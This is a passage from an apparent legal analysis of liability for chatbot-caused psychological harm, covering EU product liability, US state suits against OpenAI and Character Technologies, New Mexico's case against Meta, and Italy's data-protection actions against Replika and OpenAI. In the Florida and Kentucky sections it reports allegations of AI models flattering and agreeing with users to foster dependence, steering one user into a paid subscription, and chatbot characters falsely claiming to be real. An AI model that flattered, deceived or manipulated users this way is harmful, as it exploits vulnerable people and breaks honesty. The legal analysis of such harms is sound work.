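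A legal duty to measure long-term effects could change this. Courts presume a product defective if it breaches a mandatory safety requirement, and recital 46 applies this to products that lack legally required logging. A company that ignored a duty to study its users might face the same presumption if courts regarded the duty as a product safety requirement. The directive contains no such duty, which would fit more naturally in the EU's AI Act or Digital Services Act.

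### The student in Germany and in California

Suppose the student lives in Germany and starts using a chatbot in January 2027, the month it is released. In September, a psychiatrist diagnoses her with depression. The table compares what she would have to prove in Germany and in California.

| Issue | Under the directive | In California |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Software is a product | Unsettled; if the chatbot is a service, she would rely mainly on negligence |
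| Injury | A medically recognised illness | Serious distress and, for negligence, probably a duty to her as a "direct victim" |
| Defect or carelessness | Less safety than the public can expect, or a likely defect if proof is excessively difficult | A defective design, or less care than a reasonable company would take |
| Company's knowledge | Nothing; the company must prove that the defect was undiscoverable | For failure to warn, that it knew or had reason to know of the danger |
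| Causation | The ordinary national standard, or a likely link if proof is excessively difficult | That the chatbot was more likely than not a substantial factor |

California law is more favourable to plaintiffs in one respect. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once a plaintiff shows that a product's design caused her injury, the manufacturer may have to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The student would benefit from this rule only if a court treated the chatbot as a product.

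Causation would be difficult to prove in both places. Suppose she also went through a breakup in March. The company could argue that the difficulty lies in explaining why a person became depressed, which is an ordinary problem of proof unrelated to complex technology. She would have a good reply, because Recital 48 includes the link between a medicine or food and the onset of a health condition among its examples of complexity. If a German court thought there was a 40% chance that the chatbot had caused her illness, the outcome might depend on how it interpreted "likely", whereas a California jury that took the same view would have to reject her claim.

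If she won in Germany, she would probably recover her therapy costs, lost earnings and some money for pain and suffering. Californian juries can award far more. In K.G.M.'s social media case, punitive damages doubled the total.

### National laws, and two further proposals

A directive takes effect through national laws, and a claimant generally cannot rely on it directly against a private company. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to pass these laws. By late summer, Reed Smith counted only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as finished. Another twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no publicly known progress.

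Germany's parliament passed its law in October (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). According to *Neue Produkthaftung*, a blog post from 4 December (Januschewsky, 2026), Austria's public consultation on a draft ended in November, but the government had not yet sent a bill to parliament. After the deadline, courts in countries that missed it must interpret their existing laws in line with the directive as far as they can, but someone in the student's position may have a weaker claim there than in Germany.

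In 2022 the European Commission also proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help people prove claims based on fault, including claims against businesses that use AI but don't make it. It withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. The withdrawal matters less to the student, who is suing a manufacturer, than it would to a patient suing a clinic for carelessly giving her an unsuitable chatbot.

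In October 2026, members of the European Parliament disagreed about whether to revive the proposal. Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake", while Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, said the AI Act was enough. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) attributes much of the renewed interest to recent incidents involving AI agents. A new proposal might therefore do little about psychological harm.

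In the United States, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and let people bring federal product liability claims for harm the systems cause, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*. That classification would settle one of the main disputes in the coordinated ChatGPT cases. Claimants would still have to prove causation to the ordinary civil standard, but courts could infer a defect from some incidents, according to PolicyRisk, which tracks legislation.

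The bill would apply to lawsuits filed after it became law, even if the harm came earlier. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* identifies this as a possible constitutional problem. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains that the bill would override state law only where the two conflict.

Two more senators joined as sponsors in March 2026. As of that summer, the last action listed on BillTrack50, another legislation tracker, was the bill's referral to the Judiciary Committee on the day it was introduced. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

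## State consumer protection suits against OpenAI and Character.AI

In the private claims described so far, an injured person or bereaved family must connect the injury to a chatbot. A state attorney general can avoid much of that difficulty by suing over how a company described and sold its product. At least ten American states did this in 2026, one against Character Technologies and nine against OpenAI. They followed New Mexico, which won $942 million from Meta over Facebook and Instagram.

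### Deception and unfairness

Florida's consumer protection law is fairly typical. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably, to the consumer's detriment. Leaving out an important fact can count as deception. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably have avoided and that its benefits do not outweigh. Florida's courts have also used an older, looser definition of unfairness, which covers immoral or oppressive practices that offend public policy.

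A state can meet these definitions without proving that the product made any particular person ill. If OpenAI had advertised ChatGPT to the invented student as a safe confidant while knowing that it was not, Florida could win a penalty for the advertisement even if a breakup had caused her depression. Group figures like Kirk and colleagues', which are too weak on their own to support one person's claim, would also be more useful to a state, because it could rely on the increase across the whole group. The state would still have to prove that the company's description was misleading, which takes good evidence that the product is dangerous to at least some users.

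### New Mexico's case against Meta

New Mexico sued Meta in December 2023. The state alleged that Meta had presented its platforms as safe for children despite repeated warnings from its own employees, according to the New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026). To avoid Section 230, the state based its case on Meta's statements and design choices, not on users' posts.

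A jury heard the consumer protection claims in February and March 2026. *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), from New Mexico's First Judicial District Court, contains the instructions on counting violations. Jurors had to decide how many people under 18 in New Mexico had used the platforms because they were not properly informed of the risks, or would not have used them if properly informed. This required jurors to consider what caused teenagers to use Instagram, but not what made any of them ill.

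The jurors found 75,000 violations and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, for a total of $375 million. KANW's *Santa Fe jury awards New Mexico $375M in Meta child exploitation case* (2026) explains that they counted 37,500 young users under each of two claims, one for misrepresentation and one for unconscionable practices. The state had asked for more than $2 billion, based on 207,800 teenagers who used the platforms each month. The jurors accepted the state's proposed penalty per violation but applied it to fewer than a fifth of those users.

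A penalty counted per user grows with the number of people a company misled and has little to do with how badly anyone was hurt. A teenager who looked at Instagram for five minutes a day adds as much to the total as one who developed an eating disorder. If a court counted misleading advertisements instead of users, it might find only a few dozen violations.

The other $567 million came from a separate claim, which Judge Bryan Biedscheid decided without a jury. In August he ruled that Facebook and Instagram were a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with public health and safety, and ordered Meta to pay into a fund to reduce the harm. The fund includes $420 million for treatment and $90 million for screening, with the rest for prevention, referrals, and running and evaluating the programme. The state had proposed a 15-year plan, but Biedscheid limited it to five years and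 reduced the sum further because other social media companies shared the responsibility.

The nuisance claim required proof of causation, but only across the population. Judge Biedscheid accepted that abuse, neglect and violence in the community also put New Mexico's teenagers at risk, but held that Meta's platforms were a substantial factor in a youth mental health crisis. The evidence he cited included public health surveys, testimony from doctors and teachers, and Meta's own research. He also cited an internal report from August 2022 in which Meta employees said that 18.3% of teenagers who used Instagram in a given week showed behaviour associated with problematic use. A wellbeing evaluation would include this kind of measurement.

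Biedscheid also ordered Meta to change its platforms for minors in New Mexico, including by limiting them to 90 hours a month on Facebook and Instagram combined. Meta must also prevent minors from having romantic or sexualised conversations with its chatbots. Biedscheid noted that Meta had argued at length that teenagers evade its safety tools, yet had expressed "exasperated surprise" that they did not use its chatbots as instructed. He held that Meta should have expected such misuse. Another judge could reach the same conclusion about OpenAI if it blames users for breaking its terms.

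The order does not require Meta to determine whether teenagers' mental health improves. Meta must report on its own compliance twice a year and maintain the systems that give outside researchers access to its data. University review boards will decide which researchers and projects qualify, so Meta cannot reject a study because it might be embarrassing. The state wanted an independent monitor, but Biedscheid refused because the state's proposals were vague about what the monitor would measure and what would count as compliance.

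He was willing to order measurement when the goal was clear. Meta must report how often it detects new child sexual abuse material, then improve that rate by at least 5% over five years. A state that proposed an equally specific measure of dependence might do better than one that asked for general oversight. The order's effect is uncertain. It applies only in New Mexico and sets no deadline for the new features, and Meta has said it will appeal, according to PBS.

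### Meta's settlement with the other states

On August 26, less than three weeks after that ruling, Meta settled with nearly every other state. According to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026), 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories will share up to $17.1 billion, and Texas will receive more than $1 billion under a separate agreement. The two agreements make up the widely reported $18 billion total.

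Insurance Journal's *Meta Agrees to Pay Up to $18 Billion Over Social Media Claims* (2026) reports that Meta has committed to $12.19 billion of the main agreement, spread over ten years, and will owe the remainder only if other platforms accept similar safety terms and payouts. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, thought the deal weaker than what his own state had won but called it historic, according to Fortune (2026).

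PPC Land (2026) reported that a federal judge entered the main agreement as a consent judgment on the day the parties filed it, which makes it enforceable in court. Within six months, Meta must cut teenagers off after two hours a day, lock them out overnight and hide like counts by default.

The settlement comes closer to a duty to study users than the New Mexico order does. An independent auditor and the states will monitor Meta's compliance, and a new research foundation will study teenagers' wellbeing online, according to Scientific American. An auditor can check that Instagram locks teenagers out after two hours without finding out whether they sleep better as a result. The foundation could study that, and it would have an unusually good opportunity because the change would reach millions of teenagers within a few months. How much it learns will depend on whether Meta has to supply data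 about individual teenagers' use over time.

EPIC, an American privacy organisation, notes that the states' claims relied heavily on Meta's internal research and communications, which the states had obtained through discovery. That may make other companies more reluctant to do such research.

### Kentucky's case against Character Technologies

In January 2026, Kentucky became the first state to sue a chatbot company. Some of its allegations resemble those in *Garcia*. *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026), written by lawyers at O'Melveny for Bloomberg Government, summarises them. Kentucky says Character Technologies described its service as safe and appropriate for minors and failed to disclose that its characters could assure children they were real. Some characters had labels such as "psychologists" and "therapists". The state also alleges that one girl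 mentioned an intention to kill herself about 50 times, and that the company neither told her parents nor tried to connect her with help.

Kentucky should be able to succeed by showing that the characters' claims to be real were likely to mislead children in general. Garcia relied instead on what her son believed, which is much harder to prove.

The state wants an injunction, civil penalties and the profits from the alleged violations. There may be little profit to recover, since the company was losing money heavily before it filed for bankruptcy. A state can generally pursue a consumer protection case against a bankrupt company, but it can collect a penalty only through the bankruptcy process. An injunction might also have little effect once someone else owns the platform, unless a court makes it bind the buyer.

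### Florida's complaint against OpenAI and Sam Altman

Florida sued five OpenAI companies and their chief executive on June 1, 2026. Four of the ten counts in the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) use the state's consumer protection law, alleging unfairness, unconscionable practices, deception and the unlawful collection of children's data. The other six, which include negligence, strict product liability, fraud and public nuisance, would raise some of the problems of proof that the consumer protection counts avoid.

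Florida objects to a LinkedIn post in which OpenAI said that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default", and to the company's statement that safety is core to its mission. Florida also says OpenAI falsely represented that ChatGPT is adequately tested for safety. It treats ChatGPT's use of "I" and emotional language as a false statement too, because they suggest that the chatbot has human characteristics.

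Some of these claims are much stronger than others. Courts generally treat vague boasts as opinions that no reasonable customer relies on, and may well treat a mission statement the same way. The LinkedIn post is more specific, although the word "helps" gives OpenAI some room to dispute what it promised. The argument about "I" is the hardest to make, since most adults know that ChatGPT is software. It would work better for young children, but it fits badly with adults who have developed delusions, because the legal test is whether something would mislead a person who is acting reasonably.

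Florida relies mainly on OpenAI's publications and on what former employees have told journalists to show that the company knew of the dangers. OpenAI acknowledged in its 2023 report on GPT-4 that the model might answer unsafe requests with advice on committing crimes. Like the Raines, Florida alleges that OpenAI rushed the launch of GPT-4o in 2024 to beat Google by a day, doing one week of testing when months were needed. Altman allegedly overruled staff who wanted more time, and one employee later said, "We basically failed at the process." In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that GPT-4o's responses had become "overly supportive but disingenuous".

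This is better evidence that the launch was rushed than that OpenAI knew about gradual psychological harm. Advice on committing crimes is a different danger, and OpenAI made its admission about GPT-4o while withdrawing the update that caused the problem, which it can present as responsible behaviour. But Florida can obtain penalties without proving actual knowledge, because a violation counts as wilful if the company should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive.

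Florida alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to agree with users and prolong conversations because this produces training data and sells subscriptions. One example it gives is Allan Brooks, a plaintiff in the coordinated California cases. ChatGPT persuaded Brooks that he had made a revolutionary mathematical discovery. When it told him he would need a paid subscription to develop his theory further, he bought one. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, examined the logs and found that ChatGPT had agreed with Brooks in 86% of their exchanges and flattered him in 91%.

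The complaint also cites a *Washington Post* analysis of 47,000 conversations, in which ChatGPT said yes about ten times as often as no. That ratio is hard to interpret because yes is the right answer to many questions. The Brooks logs are more persuasive because his theory was nonsense and an honest answer would have been no.

Florida cites a study of teenagers' online posts and the 2025 trial by Fang and colleagues as evidence of dependence. It does not mention that the trial's findings about heavy users were only correlations. It also does not mention that OpenAI employees co-wrote the trial paper, which would be useful evidence of what the company knew.

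Florida seeks penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. The state says ChatGPT has millions of users there, and if a court counted one violation for each of a million users, the maximum would be $10 billion. Florida also seeks damages, the return of profits, and orders that would make OpenAI stop misrepresenting the risks, warn users about them, and obtain parents' consent before collecting data from children under 13. It lists offering a dangerous product "without adequate safety testing" as an unfair practice, but does not specifically ask the court to order any testing, such as a study that follows users for months.

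Florida is also conducting a criminal investigation, opened after prosecutors read the Florida State University gunman's conversations with ChatGPT, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*.

### The eight suits of October 2026

On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in its own courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states share lawyers and that their complaints contain long identical passages. The states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, particularly to parents. They cite the app's age ratings of 12+ and 13+ and an unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research as examples of false reassurance. They also allege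 that OpenAI used sycophancy and imitated human emotion to make users dependent. Other allegations have little to do with psychological harm, such as Iowa's separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

OpenAI now faces similar claims in nine state courts, including Florida's. Even if it lost in only some of them, it might have to change ChatGPT nationally if running different versions in different states proved impractical. Internal research that one state obtains could also help the others.

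OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had already built protections for children and wanted to work with states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company" (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). It said that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and that nearly nine in ten of those who use it do so for learning, information, skills or productivity. Even with that average, a small group could be talking to ChatGPT for hours, and those teenagers are the most likely to come to harm. The figure shows that OpenAI tracks how long teenagers use the product, so it could presumably publish figures for the heaviest users too.

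*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), a summary of reporting by the newsletter Platformer, predicts that OpenAI will use three defences that Meta also tried: that ChatGPT's replies are protected speech, that the people harmed were already in crisis, and that OpenAI has since added strong protections. These defences look weaker in a state's suit than in a private one. The First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising, and many of the deception claims are about OpenAI's own advertisements. Earlier illness matters less when the state does not have to prove that ChatGPT made anyone ill. New protections might persuade a judge that an injunction is unnecessary, but they would not excuse false statements made before OpenAI introduced them.

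No court appears to have ruled yet on whether OpenAI deceived anyone or acted unfairly.

### Investigations into what companies measure

In June 2026 several states sent OpenAI a subpoena about users' safety, a few days after the company filed to sell shares to the public. OpenAI said it would respond "constructively" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*). By October, 42 states led by New York were investigating its product safety and privacy practices, apparently as part of the same inquiry. They have not announced a result. The states can use a subpoena to obtain internal research before they decide whether to sue, whereas Florida had to rely largely on press interviews with former employees. A separate group of 42 attorneys general wrote to Character Technologies and other companies in December 2025 to demand safeguards against "sycophantic and delusional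 outputs".

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to explain how they measure, test for and monitor the negative effects of their chatbots on children and teenagers, before and after release. The companies were Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The Commission used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law.

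The Federal Trade Commission's orders require companies to describe their research but not to do any. A company that had never tracked its users over time could say so. That would be an awkward answer to give the agency that enforces the federal law on unfair practices, and some companies may have started measuring more to avoid giving it again. Courts could also use the answers to learn what is normal in the industry, but after more than a year, the Commission does not appear to have published any findings.

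### Whether a company can simply promise less

OpenAI could reduce its exposure to deception claims by deleting the LinkedIn post and writing instead that ChatGPT makes mistakes and may not suit vulnerable people. This would cost far less than a year-long study. The New Mexico order could encourage the same response. Biedscheid made accurate information central to the order and told Meta to show minors a screen with links to safety material at least once a week. Meta can do both without learning anything new about its users.

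The strategy has a commercial cost, because parents and schools want to hear that a chatbot is safe. The Federal Trade Commission expects advertisers to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it, and it usually expects scientific evidence for health claims. A company that advertised its companion as a treatment for depression would need good trials. Deception law therefore encourages research mainly by companies that want to advertise the results.

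Leaving out an important fact can also be deceptive, so a company that knows of a serious danger takes a risk by saying nothing about it. The risk is smaller for a company that has done no research, because it has fewer facts to leave out.

Unfairness claims close part of this gap because they do not depend on what the company said. Florida, for example, lists features that promote compulsive and prolonged use as unfair in themselves. A warning would not necessarily defeat such a claim. If the student became dependent too gradually to notice, she could not reasonably have avoided the dependence. The state would have a harder case if an adult had read a clear and specific warning and kept using the chatbot.

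Florida would also have to prove substantial injury. The Federal Trade Commission's 1980 policy statement on unfairness, to which Florida law gives weight, counts risks to health as substantial injury but says that emotional effects ordinarily are not enough. Depression should qualify, but loneliness might not. A state trying to show widespread injury would face the same shortage of long-term research as private plaintiffs. The companies hold much of the data that could show what happens to heavy users.

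A bolder argument is that failing to study users is itself unfair, and data security law offers a precedent. In *FTC v. Wyndham Worldwide* (2015), a federal appeals court let the FTC argue that the hotel group's careless data security was an unfair practice, even though no regulation had specified the precautions required. Wyndham later agreed to annual security audits for 20 years. A state could argue that a chatbot company acts unfairly if it holds intimate conversations with millions of people, knows that some become dependent, and never checks how they are doing.

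Florida's allegation about inadequate testing comes close to this, but its evidence is about the hurried launch of GPT-4o. OpenAI could have answered that criticism by testing the model for months before release, without following any users afterwards.

### The five questions

A company owes these duties because it does business with consumers, whether its product is a companion or a general chatbot. Executives can owe them too. Florida is suing Altman personally for allegedly directing the practices it complains about. A misleading statement can create liability before anyone is hurt, but an unfairness claim requires an injury or, under many states' laws, a likely one.

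No state has yet used these claims to make a chatbot company measure long-term effects. A settlement might be the most realistic way to do this, because a company can agree to terms a judge would hesitate to order. The 42 states investigating OpenAI could ask for a research foundation like the one Meta accepted, and insist that OpenAI give the foundation data on how individual users fare over months.

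Penalties can be very large, but they normally go to the state. The student might still get treatment through a fund like New Mexico's, or a refund of her subscription if a court ordered restitution. The best defences are that the company's statements were too vague to mislead anyone, that users could have avoided the harm, and that the chatbot's benefits outweigh the harm. The last defence could give a company a reason to do long-term research.

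## Italy's data protection case against Replika

On 2 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Luka, a San Francisco company, to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy who used its companion chatbot, Replika. The order forced Luka to shut down the service in Italy, nearly three years before Kentucky became the first American state to sue a chatbot company. The Garante enforces the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main data protection law. In 2025 it fined Luka €5 million.

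### The emergency order

Replika lets users create a virtual friend, romantic partner or mentor. Luka advertised it as a way to improve mood, calm anxiety and find love. The emergency order, Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023), cites recent press reports of tests in which the app gave children wholly unsuitable replies. The Garante confirmed that Replika asked new users only for their name, email address and gender, and did not block people who said they were underage. It also thought features meant to influence mood could increase the risks to emotionally vulnerable people.

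The breaches the Garante identified, however, were about data. Luka's privacy policy did not properly explain how the company used personal information, so the Garante could not identify a legal basis, the justification the GDPR requires for each use of someone's data. A contract with the user can be a legal basis, but Italian law does not let children make this kind of contract. The Garante cited the GDPR's general principles and its rules on legal bases, children's consent, sensitive data such as health information, and data protection by design.

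The Garante could act quickly because data protection law applies to every conversation with a chatbot, which can't reply without processing what the user has typed. The Garante did not have to decide whether Replika was a product or its replies were speech, or find a user with a diagnosis. It could find several of the faults by reading Luka's website and opening an account. The GDPR also gives special protection to children and to health data, and lets regulators restrict processing before they finish investigating. The Garante's president, Pasquale Stanzione, signed the order alone under an emergency rule that required the full board to ratify it within 30 days.

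The order took effect as soon as Luka received it, and disobeying it would have been a crime. Luka blocked Replika's app and website in Italy.

### Luka's defence, and the conditions for returning

Luka told the Garante that it did not offer Replika to minors. It said the legal basis for processing users' conversations was its contract with them, and the legal basis for using de-identified snippets to improve its model was its "legitimate interest". It also said its filters responded to talk of self-harm by changing the subject or suggesting sources of help.

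Luka denied that it collected sensitive data. It argued that users shared such information spontaneously and had therefore explicitly consented to its use. This argument is weak because a person who tells a companion chatbot that she is depressed has not thereby agreed to the company's use of that information.

In June 2023 the Garante suspended the block on six conditions. Luka had to show Italian users an updated privacy policy, ask for their age, stop rejected children from immediately entering a different birth date, and make it easy for people to see or delete their data. It also had to submit plans for keeping out under-18s and for letting users flag inappropriate replies. None of the conditions concerned how long people talked to Replika or how attached they became.

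### The 2025 decision

The Garante opened formal proceedings in February 2024. Luka neither replied nor asked for a hearing. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025) sets out three main breaches, which the Garante assessed as of the date of the emergency order. The Garante also checked what Luka had fixed since then.

| Breach | GDPR articles | On 2 February 2023 | Still wrong in April 2025 |
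|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | 5(1)(a) and 6 | The privacy policy did not give a legal basis for each use of data, and gave none for developing the model | Luka had corrected the policy, but the Garante had not yet assessed whether its legal bases were valid |
| Transparency | 5(1)(a), 12 and 13 | The policy was only in English, omitted how long Luka kept data, and was misleading about transfers to the United States | The same three faults |
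| Age verification | 5(1)(c), 24 and 25(1) | Luka had no age checks at registration or during use | Children could change their birth date after registering, or try again in a private browsing window |

Luka had claimed that the app already had an age gate before the order, but the Garante found none.

The age verification breach shows how a privacy regulator has to address psychological risks through data protection rules. The Garante was worried that children would receive sexual or otherwise harmful replies. Article 5(1)(c) requires data minimisation, which means that a service may collect no more data than it needs. Since Luka said Replika was only for adults, it did not need children's data, so it collected too much by failing to keep children out. The Garante also cited self-harm cases that foreign media had linked to the chatbot as evidence of how serious the risk was, but it did not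 have to prove that Replika had caused any of them.

The Garante also dropped its allegation about children's consent, again reasoning that Replika was not offered to minors. Yet the Garante had noted in its emergency order that Luka's terms of service let people under 18 use Replika with a parent's permission. The Garante no longer included the allegation about sensitive data when it began formal proceedings, so its decision does not settle whether Luka could lawfully use what people told Replika about their health.

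The Garante gave Luka 30 days to correct the remaining faults. The fine was the 74th largest of 3,051 listed in GDPR Enforcement Tracker's *Luka Inc*. Replika was earning about $2 million a month in early 2023, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Italy bans U.S.-based AI chatbot Replika from using personal data*, so the fine was less than three months' revenue at that rate.

Luka has appealed, and no outcome appears to be public. The published decision omits the reasoning behind the fine while the appeal is pending, so outsiders can't tell how much the psychological risks contributed to it. When the authority announced the fine in Garante Privacy's *AI* (2025), it also opened a separate inquiry into how Luka had trained Replika's model, asking what personal data Luka had used, whether the company had anonymised it, and how the company had assessed the risks.

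### How a company can comply and still foster dependence

Suppose the invented student had lived in Milan and confided in Replika instead of ChatGPT. If Luka had corrected every fault identified in the decision, she could have read a privacy policy in Italian and learned how long the company kept her messages. As an adult, she would have passed the age check. Replika could still have agreed with her every night for eight months, as ChatGPT did.

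The Garante is aware that people can become dependent on chatbots, but the GDPR has no rule against making them dependent. In July 2025, the Garante's president, Pasquale Stanzione, said that at least one in six people aged 11 to 25 had asked a chatbot for the kind of advice a psychologist gives, and that a third of them had become dependent, according to L'Indipendente's *Sempre più adolescenti puntano ai rapporti parasociali con l'IA* (2025).

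The GDPR may come closest to a duty of care for psychological harm in Article 5(1)(a), which requires companies to process data "fairly". In their guidelines on data protection by design, European regulators interpret fairness as including a duty not to exploit people's needs or vulnerabilities. A regulator could argue that a company breaches this duty when it uses what a lonely person has disclosed to keep her talking. The Garante's formal findings under Article 5(1)(a) were about the provision's other two principles, lawfulness and transparency, so it did not test this argument against Luka.

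The student could also seek compensation herself under Article 82. In *UI v Österreichische Post* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that distress does not have to reach a minimum level of seriousness. She could therefore claim without the diagnosis she would need under the Product Liability Directive. But she would have to prove that a breach of the GDPR caused her distress, and publishing a privacy policy only in English is unlikely to have caused depression.

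### Whether an impact assessment must cover mental health

The GDPR's strongest link to wellbeing is the data protection impact assessment. Article 35 requires a company to carry one out before processing data in a way likely to create a high risk to people's "rights and freedoms". The company must describe the processing, explain why it is necessary, assess the risks and set out how it will reduce them. If a high risk would remain, it must consult the regulator before processing starts.

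Under guidelines that European regulators adopted in 2017, data processing that meets at least two of nine criteria for high risk usually requires an assessment. The criteria include sensitive data, vulnerable people, large-scale processing and new technology. Replika seems to meet all four, and ChatGPT probably does too.

There is a good argument that "rights and freedoms" includes mental health. Recital 75 of the GDPR refers to processing that could cause "physical, material or non-material damage", and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects a person's mental integrity. The Garante's decision also supports this view, because the regulator counted replies unsuited to a child's "psychophysical development" among the risks that data protection law is meant to limit.

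A chatbot's conversation is hard to separate from its handling of data, although a company could object that the assessment covers only data risks and that dependence comes from the conversation. Replika generates its replies by processing the user's messages, and Luka told the Garante that it kept information from earlier chats to make the conversation feel seamless. Using the student's data is therefore part of what could make her attached. This dispute does not arise under online safety laws that require companies to assess the risks of the service itself.

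Luka gave the Garante an impact assessment, but it was undated and unsigned. The Garante examined it mainly for evidence that Luka had chosen its legal bases before February 2023, which an undated document could not provide. In its decision, the Garante criticised Luka for not assessing in advance the risks to children who used Replika, but the remedy it ordered was better age checks. It made no finding under Article 35 and did not require Luka to assess dependence.

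A British case came closer to enforcing the duty itself. In October 2023, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office provisionally found that Snap had not adequately assessed the risks of its chatbot, My AI, particularly to users aged 13 to 17. It closed the case in 2024 after Snap produced a fuller assessment. The regulator's public criticism was about data protection risks, so the case does not establish that Snap had to consider dependence. Companies don't have to publish their assessments, and other regulators may have raised dependence privately.

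Even an assessment that covered dependence could consist mostly of predictions. Article 35 requires the company to review the assessment when the risk changes, and Article 24 requires it to update its safeguards where necessary. A regulator could argue that once a company has identified dependence as a risk, it can't know whether its safeguards work without following some users over time. This is probably the best argument in data protection law for requiring a wellbeing evaluation, but it infers a specific duty from two general provisions.

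Data protection law can also make such research harder. A company that analyses conversations for signs of depression creates new health data, and would normally need explicit consent or a specific legal exception to do so. Garante Privacy's *Relazione sull'attività 2025* (2026) describes how the regulator warned an Italian start-up about software that estimated workers' stress from their workplace chats, even though its use was voluntary. Employees may feel pressure to agree, so the warning does not show that the Garante would object to a study of willing chatbot users, such as the volunteers in Fang and colleagues' trial. Screening everyone's conversations without asking would be riskier for a company, but it might be the only way to learn about the heavy users who would never join a study.

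### Italy's fine against OpenAI

The Garante also acted against ChatGPT. On 30 March 2023, ten days after a data breach, it temporarily banned OpenAI from processing Italian users' data. It suspended the ban on 11 April in return for a list of changes. Within weeks, OpenAI had introduced a privacy notice, an age verification system and a way for people to keep their data out of training, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

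In November 2024, the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. The allegations resembled those against Luka: no established legal basis for training, an inadequate privacy policy and no age checks. The Garante also accused OpenAI of failing to report the data breach to it and failing to run an earlier information campaign. The allegations did not include psychological dependence, even though ChatGPT already had many more users than Replika.

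A judge in Rome annulled the Garante's whole decision against OpenAI on 18 March 2026, without considering whether the company had broken the law (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). The ruling depends on the GDPR's "one-stop shop", under which a company with its main or only EU office in one country normally answers to that country's regulator for processing that affects people across the EU. OpenAI had no such office when ChatGPT launched, so each national authority could act. Ireland's regulator formally recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary in February 2024, a few weeks after the Garante opened its case and nine months before the Garante imposed the fine.

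The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches that had ended before the recognition, and it had sent Ireland only the material on continuing ones. The judge disagreed, relying on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators. Under that opinion, a pending case should move to the new lead authority unless the first regulator has already made its final decision. She also thought a regulator's power to act should not depend on first deciding whether a breach had ended.

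The law firm ADVANT Nctm, in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), expects Ireland to take over the allegations. *Establish, Then Escape?*, a commentary on the ruling, doubts that Ireland can punish conduct that ended before OpenAI had an office there. If it cannot, a company could escape punishment for a careless launch by opening an EU office while regulators were still investigating. That would be a serious drawback of the judge's rule, even though the rule is simple to apply. The Garante had not decided whether to appeal when the ruling came out, and no later decision appears to be public.

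The ruling could matter to Luka, which told the Garante in 2023 that it had an establishment in the Netherlands. The Garante rejected this claim because Luka had supplied no company name, address or registration document. If Luka could prove that it had a genuine Dutch establishment before April 2025, it could argue that the Garante had no power to fine it. Opening one after the decision would be too late under the Rome court's reasoning.

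The judge noted that Article 66 lets national regulators take urgent provisional measures even when another country's regulator is in charge. These measures can last no more than three months, so Italy could still suspend a dangerous chatbot but might have to leave any lasting remedy to Ireland.

### The five questions

The data protection duties fall mainly on the company that decides why and how to use personal data, whether its chatbot is a companion or a general one. They begin when the company starts handling data from people in the EU. Florida has made a similar but narrower claim in the US, that OpenAI unlawfully collected children's data.

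No provision expressly requires a company to measure how its chatbot affects people over time. An impact assessment might lead to such research, but only if a regulator insisted on evidence as well as predictions.

The maximum fine for the most serious breaches is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum for failing to carry out an impact assessment is half that. Fines go to the state. A suspension may worry a company more, since it stops the service at once. OpenAI changed ChatGPT within weeks of the Italian ban, more than a year before the Garante fined the company.

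A company's best defence may be that a different regulator has jurisdiction, as OpenAI successfully argued. If the complaint is about dependence, the company can also argue that it handled the user's data lawfully and that the GDPR does not regulate a user's attachment to a chatbot.

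## California's and New York's companion chatbot laws

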